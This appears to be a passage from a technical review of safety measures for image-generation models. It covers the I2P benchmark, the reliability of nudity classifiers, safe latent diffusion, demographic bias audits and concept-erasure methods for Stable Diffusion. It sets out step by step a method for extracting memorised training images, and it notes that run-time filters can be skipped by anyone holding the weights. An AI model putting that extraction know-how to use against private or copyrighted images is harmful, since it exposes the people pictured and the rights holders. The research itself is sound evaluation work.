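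The group generated ten images per prompt, 47,030 for each model or setting, and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, NudeNet or Q16, flagged it. They set NudeNet to count only exposed genitalia, while Q16 covers offensive content more broadly. The classifiers flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images. By category, the rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

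Version 2.0, whose training data had been filtered for pornography, scored 40%. Its rate for sexual prompts fell from 35% to 29%, while its rates for violence and hate rose slightly. In a second test, the group combined a neutral phrase about the human body with the names of 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and checked them for nudity with NudeNet alone. The rate fell much further, from 36% in version 1.4 to 12% in version 2.0. Q16 probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, since it can flag an image from a sexual prompt for reasons other than nudity. If so, version 2's changes reduced nudity considerably and left the other categories nearly unchanged.

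The country test also showed an ethnic bias. Over 75% of version 1.4's images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The training data was public, so the group could search it for the source of the bias. Among the 100 LAION images closest to the Japanese phrase, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

### The added safety term

Safe latent diffusion extends classifier-free guidance. At each step, besides the usual e_cond and e_uncond, the denoiser makes a third prediction, e_unsafe, from a fixed text that names the unwanted content. The difference e_unsafe − e_uncond is the direction in which that text would pull the image. To push the other way, the method subtracts a multiple μ of it from the ordinary guidance direction, e_cond − e_uncond:

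e = e_uncond + w[(e_cond − e_uncond) − μ(e_unsafe − e_uncond)]

With the same μ everywhere, this would alter every picture, harmless ones included. The method therefore sets μ separately for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s·|e_cond − e_unsafe|) where e_cond − e_unsafe < λ
μ = 0 elsewhere

Here λ is a threshold and s is a strength. (The paper's formula has max instead of min, but its text describes a cap at 1, which requires min.) In the paper's four settings, from "weak" to "maximum", s ranges from 200 to 5,000, so the cap applies to all but the smallest differences and μ works almost like a switch.

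Take the earlier example, with e_uncond = 0.20, e_cond = 0.30 and w = 7.5, where ordinary guidance gave 0.95. The "strong" setting has λ = 0.025 and s = 2,000. If e_unsafe = 0.32, then e_cond − e_unsafe = −0.02, which is below λ, so μ = 1 and

e = 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05

If e_unsafe = 0.22, the difference is 0.08, μ is zero, and e stays at 0.95.

Where μ = 1, the formula simplifies to e_uncond + w(e_cond − e_unsafe). A negative prompt with the same text would give e_unsafe + w(e_cond − e_unsafe), so the two differ only in their starting point. The "maximum" setting has a λ of 1, which turns the term on nearly everywhere, and this is why it often produced images much like those from a negative prompt. The milder settings apply the term in fewer places, and only after several steps so that the composition can form first. All but the weakest of them also add a running average of earlier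 corrections.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images flagged on I2P | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | not given |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

A plain negative prompt did about as well as the method's medium setting and needs only two predictions per step instead of three, so it is a strong baseline. At the maximum setting, FID worsened by 30%, far more than chance variation would explain. However, people rated the altered image as equal or better in quality in about 63% of comparisons. Because that figure counts ties in the method's favour, it shows no obvious damage rather than an improvement.

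Anyone can send I2P prompts to an API if the terms of service allow it, but the results reflect the model and the provider's filters together. The safety term must be added inside the sampling loop, which an API doesn't let users access.

### Objections to the prompts

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that I2P's prompts are too unclear and too rarely produce risky images. By their measure, 32% of images from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 74% from their own 6,432 prompts. They also object that I2P's labels come from automatic tools without human checks, and that it leaves out categories such as copyright and politics.

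Whether the complaint about effectiveness holds depends on what a test is for. I2P estimates how often prompts like those users actually write lead to offensive pictures, including pictures nobody asked for, while a set of explicit requests measures whether a model will comply. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite every prompt, then discarded those that failed to produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. This selection raises the scores of those two models compared with others.

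I2P has a similar bias, which its critics mention less. Lexica returns images that resemble the search term, so prompts entered the collection because Stable Diffusion had already generated suitable images from them. An unrelated model may score lower on I2P because the prompts were not selected based on its outputs. This bias matters much less when comparing one model before and after a change. The missing categories are harder to defend, and a paper that reports only I2P has not tested them.

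### Objections to the judges

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built Q16 to help people document datasets, not to audit image generators, and described it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. Question 16 is whether a dataset contains anything that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. Q16 leaves CLIP unchanged and learns two vectors, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. It gives each image the label of the closer vector.

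Q16's training examples came from a collection of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale from 1 to 5. The 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as acceptable. Q16 reached 96.3% accuracy, but this figure covers only clear cases, because the 1,267 pictures in between belonged to neither class. Schramowski and colleagues deliberately made Q16 over-inclusive because they intended a person to review what it flagged, but in I2P tests there is usually no such review.

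Schramowski and Kersting also worked on *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which acknowledges that the classifier's false-positive rate is roughly equal to the 9% of images still flagged at the maximum setting. If 9% of harmless images and all harmful images are flagged, a measured rate m corresponds to a true rate of (m − 0.09)/0.91. The unmodified model's 39% becomes 33%, the strong setting's 13% becomes about 4%, and the maximum setting's 9% becomes zero. False positives at this rate make a good method look worse than it is and make methods that all score around 10% nearly impossible to rank.

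But these classifiers make mistakes. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had three people label about 10,000 images from LAION-5B and Lexica as safe or unsafe, then compared eight classifiers with those labels. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that get flagged, and which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On sexual content, NudeNet scored 0.624 overall and 0.596 on the AI-generated half, while Stable Diffusion's own checker, which the Darmstadt group had rejected for its false alarms, scored 0.785. Q16 and NudeNet together, the combination used for I2P, scored 0.665 across the categories they cover.

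In NudeNet's defence, it was built to detect particular body parts, and its task here was harder because a picture can be sexual without showing any of them. Its narrowness does allow a paper to state exactly which parts it counted. Many papers don't, although a rate that counts only exposed genitalia will be far lower than one that also counts bare chests.

People also disagree about the right answer, especially for art. The annotators in *UnsafeBench* reached a kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Qu and colleagues count nudity in a painting as unsafe if the content would be unsafe in a photograph, whereas *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) treats all artistic nudity as safe, so a classifier that flags a painted nude could be scored as correct in the first study but not in the second. This affects I2P, because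 its prompts come from a gallery with many such pictures.

Researchers can reasonably defend using automated judges such as NudeNet and Q16 on two grounds. First, errors partly cancel when the same judge scores the same model before and after a change, as long as the change does not alter the kind of image that confuses the judge. Safe latent diffusion's medium setting tends to turn nudity into swimwear, which is a borderline case, so the errors do not fully cancel. Second, these judges are cheaper to use than larger models. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, scored 0.847 on sexual content, but Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes per thousand images. At that rate, a single I2P run would have cost $940 and taken 39 hours. NudeNet and Q16 run on a researcher's own machine, and their weights stay the same from one paper to the next. Newer safety classifiers are more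 capable, though they often disagree with one another too. Having people check a few hundred images from each condition would settle many of these doubts at modest cost.

### Recovering training images

A model that has memorised a training image can reproduce it almost exactly, which is a problem if the image is private or under copyright. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 for memorisation in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

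1. They looked for near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images, because repeated images are much more likely to be memorised, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
2. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.
3. They searched each set of 500 for repetition. Different random seeds normally produce different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its images were nearly identical.
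4. They compared the flagged images with the training images, and counted a match if the root-mean-square difference between pixels was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This yielded 94 training images. The researchers then checked the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies. (The paper gives the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107.) The 94 images represent about one in 3,700 of the captions tried, and those were the captions most likely to work. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 copies in the training data. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual training images, they recovered none. The risk from this method was evidently very small for a typical picture that appears once in the data. But 58% of the recovered images were photographs of a recognisable person, and the result disproved a common assumption that diffusion models do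 not store individual images.

Researchers needed the training set's captions and duplicate counts to choose sensible starting points for the search. They also needed the original images to confirm memorisation, since a model may produce ten identical outputs simply because it has little variety for some prompts. The model's portrait of Barack Obama, for example, was easily recognisable but did not count because it matched no particular training photograph. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the same dependence on captions and searchable data as a limit of this whole line of work.

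Several of the researchers worked at Google, and they repeated the test on the company's unreleased Imagen model. They recovered 23 images from its 1,000 most duplicated prompts and concluded that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The two models' rates are not directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion search covered many more images, including ones with fewer copies. The test on unusual images is better evidence for the conclusion. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen's training data is private, so the researchers could not publish the matches and outsiders cannot check them.

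The sampling stage used only prompts and finished images, so it could have been run through an API. At one cent per image, the 175 million images would have cost $1.75 million. Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reduced the computation by several orders of magnitude. He also obtained near-copies from Midjourney v4, a closed service, and from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Some of the newer systems he tested had been trained on deduplicated data but still produced images that copied most of an original.

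Other parts of the work by Nasr and colleagues required full control over training. They trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and used the models' training loss to guess which images each had been trained on. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they correctly identified over 70% of the training images. They also removed near-duplicates from the data and trained again, which modestly reduced the number of regenerated images, from 1,280 to 986.

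### Who appears in pictures of workers

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied what kinds of people image models show at work. They took 146 occupations from US labour statistics and generated 210 portraits per occupation with each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The people in the portraits were invented, so they had no actual gender or ethnicity, and the team did not want to assign labels by appearance. Instead, they generated a second set of 2,040 portraits from prompts that specified gender and ethnicity, in 68 combinations, and used an algorithm to sort these into 24 clusters of similar images. They then assigned each occupational portrait to its nearest cluster. The table shows how many were assigned to clusters made up mostly of images whose prompts included the word "woman".

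| Occupations, ranked by share of women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Version 1.4 came close to the workforce's gender balance in the most male and most female occupations, but made mixed occupations look more male than they are. DALL-E 2 exaggerated the share of men in mixed occupations much more. Cluster membership is a stand-in for how a viewer would see the person, so the differences between systems are more reliable than the percentages. An independent check, in which a captioning model described the portraits, ranked the systems in the same order. Women made up 38% of the gendered descriptions for version 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2, compared with 47%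 in the workforce figures.

Version 2 was thus more skewed than its predecessor. Luccioni and colleagues note that OpenAI had seen bias increase when it filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data. Stability AI's strict filter may have had the same effect, though version 2's new text encoder could also be responsible. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight more recent open models and finds all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 fairly balanced by sex, but still poor at showing racial diversity.

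Of these early audits, the one by Luccioni and colleagues depended least on access to model weights. They tested DALL-E 2 entirely through its API and could have tested the other models the same way. But they were less sure of the DALL-E 2 results, because they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether the model stayed the same from day to day. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a change to make its pictures of people more diverse, and many users suspected that it worked by adding words to prompts.

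Finding where a bias arises requires access to the model's internals. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral prompts with versions that specify a man or a woman, and measures the differences in the prompt vectors, during denoising and in the final image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the gender disparity already appeared in the prompt vectors, before the U-Net ran, even though version 2 uses a different text encoder. The U-Net may well add to the disparity. Sampling settings may also influence bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) investigates this by keeping Stable Diffusion 2.1's weights fixed and varying how it samples pictures of lawyers.

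## 2023 and 2024: removing concepts by editing the weights

Safe latent diffusion and negative prompts act while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out. In March 2023, researchers began to publish concept-erasure methods, which edit the weights themselves to remove concepts such as an artist's style, a celebrity or nudity. The best known are ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE, and their original results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

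### ESD: training a model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the concept's name and no images. They start from a description of the model they want. It should generate an image x less often the more strongly the original model associates x with the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

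The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule gives P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). After substituting this, they take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. P(c) drops out because it does not depend on x:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The factor is the same for every term, so it cancels, and the gradients become noise predictions:

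e_target = e_uncond − η(e_cond − e_uncond)

Using this formula separately at each noise level is an approximation, and the result is the formula for classifier-free guidance with w = −η. In the earlier example, where e_uncond = 0.20 and e_cond = 0.30, the target for η = 1 is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the edited model learns to predict 0.10 for the concept's name and still predicts 0.20 without a prompt, ordinary guidance at w = 7.5 pushes the image away from the concept, giving 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95.

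The training loop uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes.

1. The changing copy starts from random noise and partly denoises it, with the concept's name as the prompt.
2. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for this half-finished latent, with the name and without it.
3. The training code combines the two predictions into e_target.
4. The changing copy makes its own prediction with the name, and the optimizer adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to e_target.

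Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per concept, using one latent each time. For nudity, they tested the edited model on the I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134, a reduction of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

Raising η above 1 removes slightly more nudity but does much more harm to other images. At η = 1, the edit removed 83% of the nudity, and accuracy on images of ten ordinary object classes fell by 7%. At η = 3, the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%.

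Thirteen people also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Version 1.4's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly higher than real works by similar artists (3.16). After ESD, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for safe latent diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten classes, editing a separate model for each, and checked the generated images with a standard classifier. Its accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The model edited to remove "church" still produced church buildings, though without crosses, and the classifier recognised 54.2% of its images as churches.

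### Which layers to change

ESD comes in two forms. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the U-Net, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. Those other layers help to draw a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it, so changing them affects the concept in those images too. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, elements of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts with his name. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

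ESD-u also removed more nudity than ESD-x in later tests. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 743 NudeNet detections on I2P for version 1.4, 315 after ESD-x and 123 after ESD-u. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports the same ordering for its own method at every detection threshold tested.

But the choice of layers may matter less than these results suggest. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) describes SDD, which trains only cross-attention and still removes much more nudity than ESD-x. The paper suggests that ESD's negative target may be the reason ESD does worse. According to *All but One* (2023), SDD instead trains the concept's prediction towards that of an empty prompt, which corresponds to η = 0 in the formula above. If this explanation is right, the advantage of ESD-u is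 specific to ESD and does not show where U-Nets in general store nudity.

*All but One* also criticizes ESD because it tends to turn an erased concept into something completely unrelated. Lu and colleagues saw this with celebrities, for whom ESD often produced pictures without a face. This happens because ESD's training target moves the model away from the erased concept without specifying what to generate instead.

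### Concept Ablation: choosing a replacement

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that maps the target concept onto a broader anchor concept chosen by the user. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, then produces an ordinary cat.

To prepare the training data, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and made a second copy of each prompt with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat". During training, the code adds noise to one of the cat images and asks the network for two predictions, one with the anchor prompt a and one with the target prompt c. The loss, apart from a weight that depends on the noise level, is the distance between them:

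L = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, a, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖

The code blocks the gradient through the anchor's prediction. Without this, training could also reduce the loss by making ordinary cats look like Grumpy Cat. A second loss term continues normal training on the cat images, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", and the model should still generate ordinary cats from that word.

Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler version that pairs the target prompt with anchor images and uses the standard diffusion loss. It learned more slowly and harmed similar concepts somewhat more than the main version, which takes about five minutes per concept.

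They tested four characters, four artists and eight memorised training images of the kind that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes. The share of outputs that closely copied a memorised image fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average. Removing memorised images required training the whole U-Net, whereas training only the cross-attention matrices was enough for characters and styles.

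Kumari and colleagues report that after they removed Van Gogh, the model still produced his *Starry Night* when a prompt gave the painting's title, so they had to remove the title separately. Pictures in Monet's style also got slightly worse. They write that someone with the weights can train the concept back in, whereas the ESD paper had claimed that its edits could not be circumvented even by someone with the weights. Later tests of whether erased concepts are really gone support Kumari and colleagues' more cautious view.

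Concept Ablation did poorly when other researchers used it for broader concepts. Lu and colleagues tried to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and birds, and CLIP still recognised the erased class in 98.3% of images, compared with 98.6% before. On I2P, they counted 838 exposed body parts after Concept Ablation, up from 743 before. An anchor works well if the target is one particular instance of it, but it is much less obvious what should replace "nudity".

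### UCE: solving for the new weights

ESD and Concept Ablation both need many training steps. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. The method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn prompt vectors into keys and values in cross-attention. The paper does not specify its version of Stable Diffusion, but its baseline accuracies match those of version 1.4 in the ESD paper for every class.

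For each matrix, the user supplies a set E of concepts to edit, with a replacement c* for each, and a set P of concepts to preserve. The new matrix W should treat each edited concept as the old matrix treated its replacement, and should treat each preserved concept as before:

min_W Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution:

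W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the concepts' vectors span the whole space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1. UCE guarantees this by adding one unit vector per dimension to the preserve set. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out that the calculation uses only text vectors, so it doesn't require generating images or computing gradients through the model.

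A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), its replacement is (0, 1), and the only concept to preserve is also (0, 1). The second bracket is then the identity, and the first gives

W = [0 0; 1 1]

with rows separated by a semicolon. This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) in place, so it meets both requirements exactly. Now take a third concept at (0.6, 0.8), which is on neither list. The old matrix left it alone, but the new one sends it to (0, 0.6 + 0.8) = (0, 1.4). The concept has lost everything it shared with the erased one and has become 40% longer. Nobody asked for this change. It happens because a matrix acts on all vectors at once, so an edit to one direction affects every concept with a component in that direction.

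Protecting the third concept helps only partly. With (0.6, 0.8) added to the preserve set, the solution becomes

W = [0.18 0.24; 0.82 0.76]

and the third concept moves to (0.30, 1.10), about half as far as before. But the erased concept now goes to (0.18, 0.82) and keeps some of its old content, and the concept at (0, 1), which had been safe, shifts to (0.24, 0.76). Three requirements do not fit into two dimensions, so the formula spreads the error among them. Real prompt vectors leave far more room, but it still runs out when the lists get long enough.

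Gandikota and colleagues tested this with 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. The results below are for COCO captions, which are unrelated to the artists.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

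The model remained usable after up to 100 erasures, but after 500 it failed even on everyday scenes. Erasing ten artists while keeping the rest nearly unaffected required a preserve list of at least 500 other artists.

UCE erased single objects better than ESD-u did. Accuracy on the erased class fell to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, and accuracy on the other classes did not fall. UCE was worse at removing nudity, for which it substitutes the empty prompt. It reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. This fits the earlier argument about layers, since UCE changes only cross-attention.

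The same formula can also reduce bias. To balance the pictures for a profession, UCE gives the profession's name a target that mixes in attributes such as "female". Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal split between men and women fell from 67% to 22%.

### MACE: a hundred concepts at once

MACE ("mass concept erasure") combines a UCE-style calculation with training. Lu and colleagues noticed that erasing a phrase is not enough, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In a prompt about an airplane in the sky, the vectors for the other words also carry traces of the airplane, and they found that these traces alone could make the model draw it.

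The method therefore starts with the surrounding words. It uses least squares to change the key and value matrices so that each of these words has the effect it would have if "airplane" were replaced by something generic.

MACE then trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The original model generates eight images of the concept, and segmentation software marks where the object is. Over 50 steps, training reduces the attention from the marked area to the concept's name. Training focuses on the later denoising steps because the early ones produce only a vague outline that could be anyone, so changing them to remove Bill Clinton would also affect Bill Murray.

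Finally, another least-squares calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of matrices, fitted to reproduce the output that each concept's own LoRA would give for that concept.

Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from version 1.4 and used face-recognition software to test the model on them and 100 others. The unmodified model produced recognisable faces for 96.5% of the first group and 93.9% of the second. After MACE, the figures were 4.3% and 84.6%. Combining the LoRAs in a weighted sum instead removed the targets almost completely, but left only 32.2% of the other celebrities recognisable. Most of MACE's precision comes from its merging method and the choice of denoising steps.

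MACE also had the fewest detections of exposed body parts on I2P, with 111 compared with 123 for ESD-u and 182 for UCE. These totals include harmless parts such as feet, which made up 39 of MACE's 111. The lead over ESD-u is small enough that counting a different list of body parts could change the ranking.

### From a hundred to two thousand

Since MACE, several groups have tried to make mass erasure faster or less damaging. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) spreads its edits over several layers of the text encoder, arguing that one layer cannot hold so many. *SPEED* (2025) returns to UCE's least-squares problem. Its derivation weights the erasing and preserving terms separately, so a user can trade one against the other.

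Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding any correction to the old matrix. Their method, OCE, instead multiplies the matrix by a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection), which preserves the length of every output and the angles between outputs. In the two-dimensional example, the bystander at (0.6, 0.8) would keep its length of 1 rather than grow to 1.4. However, a rotation cannot send (1, 0) to (0, 1) while leaving (0, 1) in place, because it must preserve the right angle between them. OCE therefore works on the whole space that the erased concepts span and does not require each concept to match a particular replacement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an erased concept may, as a result, turn into something in between.

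They compared the methods on version 1.4, using one A100 data-centre GPU. The last two columns show how often face-recognition software identified the celebrities after the methods had removed 100 of them.

| Method | Seconds to erase 10 | Seconds to erase 100 | Erased celebrities recognised | Others recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | | | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 1,200 | 5,400 | 0.8% | 11.1% |
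| ESD | 300 | 1,800 | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| UCE | 1.5 | 2.1 | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 200 | 1,800 | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| OCE | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.4% | 94.4% |

SPEED's time excludes the preparation of its preserve set. In this comparison, MACE takes half an hour and no longer gives better results than the faster methods. Even the slowest method, at 90 minutes, takes far less time than training the model from scratch, so running time matters mainly to someone who has to handle new removal requests every day. Concept Ablation lost nearly all the other celebrities too, so its 0.8% is less impressive than it looks.

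Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, removing 2,072 concepts from version 1.4 at once: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters. Their method, ETC, puts each name into thousands of sentences to learn how its text vector varies. It then trains an added network to redirect the likely vectors for that name and leave the unlikely ones unchanged. Automatic judges for styles and characters are unreliable, so 203 people judged whether the concept was still present and whether the image was good, giving 8,120 responses in total.

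For celebrities, people still saw the erased person in 9.9% of ETC's images and the preserved person in 68.8%. The corresponding figures were 39.6% and 46.8% for MACE, and 21.6% and 21.7% for SPEED, which no longer distinguished between the people it should remove and those it should keep. ETC is clearly better at this scale, though nearly a third of its images of preserved celebrities no longer showed the right person. Seo and colleagues also removed 515 concepts from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer transformer-based model.

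### Why the same method scores so differently

Seo and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 50 celebrities. Its result for UCE is hard to reconcile with that of Sun and colleagues, because both used version 1.4 and the same face-recognition software. Seo and colleagues found that UCE damaged the model so badly that only 0.1% of the erased celebrities and 1.4% of the others were still recognisable. Sun and colleagues found 38.9% and 88.3%, which means UCE had edited the model too weakly to erase many of its targets.

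When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE and protected 900, the FID was 15.09. Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artists with UCE but had only 100 to retain, and the FID was 77.72. UCE's users have to choose the preserve list and the weights on the two halves of the formula, and these choices could well explain the gap.

ESD also varies with its settings. The original paper used 1,000 training steps and a learning rate of 0.00001. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which erases concepts one after another, uses ESD as a baseline with 200 steps per concept and ten times that learning rate. Those settings may suit the task, but they make this version of ESD a different baseline from the original.

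Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing their own method and had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. Researchers who run benchmarks without promoting a method avoid this bias, but they still have to choose settings.

### What the benchmarks found on removal

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 13 methods removed nudity, violence and horror from version 1.4. They gave each method the same 14 keywords, generated images from four sets of prompts, including I2P, and had a vision-language model judge the results. They chose this model because its judgments agreed best with labels from three human experts.

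| Method | Reduction in unsafe images | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe latent diffusion, maximum | 91.8% | 33.43 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 26.32 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.24 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 19.26 |
| ESD-x | 7.9% | 18.64 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.77 |

UCE achieved 26.1%. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts, did best of the weight edits at 70.6%, but it took the longest to train. A plain negative prompt, which needs no training, did slightly better.

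ESD-u's 5.4% is far below the 83% in its own paper. The 83% covered only nudity, while the task here was broader, and 14 words about three different themes may not give ESD a clear direction to move away from. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure to ESD's sensitivity to settings. Their result is good evidence that the same ESD settings do not work for every task, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned ESD removes nudity. MACE's FID of 51.24, the worst in the table, is also far above the 13.42 that Lu and colleagues reported after removing four words for nudity.

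Chen and colleagues recommend the run-time methods when time is short, but not for published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can bypass these methods. Users can't do this when a company runs the model on its own servers, and on these figures such a company would have little reason to edit the weights.

### What they found on damage

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, looked for the kind of harm that the two-dimensional example predicts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 related concepts, such as cats and tigers, or Van Gogh and Cézanne. They erased one concept from version 1.4 and measured how often CLIP recognised the erased concept and its relatives. In the table, a good method has low numbers in the "erased" columns and high numbers in the "similar" ones.

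| | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Receler, like AdvUnlearn, trains against adversarial prompts. These two methods removed target concepts most thoroughly, but they also made similar artists less than half as recognisable. UCE did the least damage to other concepts but left the most of the target concept in place. In one case, a model edited to remove "koala" could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly. Amara and colleagues conclude that the edited models are not ready for deployment. This seems fair for a general-purpose product, although a developer who has to remove sexual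 content may accept some harm to neighbouring concepts that would be unacceptable when removing a cartoon character.

To see whether removing nudity also affected ordinary images of bodies, Chen and colleagues compared how much each method suppressed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it suppressed feet, armpits and bellies. SalUn, which uses unsafe images to find the weights it should change, suppressed the second group more than the first, apparently because the edited model had learned to avoid bodies in general.

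A prompt can also contain an erased concept alongside harmless ones. For example, if a politician has been erased from a model and a user asks for a picture of him riding a bicycle past a church, the model should still draw a cyclist and a church. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier evaluations overlooked this and that many of the prompts used in them for nudity and other harmful content were ineffective. They built a new dataset and a measure of how well a model keeps the harmless part of a mixed prompt. In the preprint (2024), they acknowledge a weakness in how they score artistic styles, because the benchmark has no style classifier and relies on CLIP scores. A broken image can therefore be scored as a successful removal.

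## 2023 to 2026: testing whether a removed concept is gone

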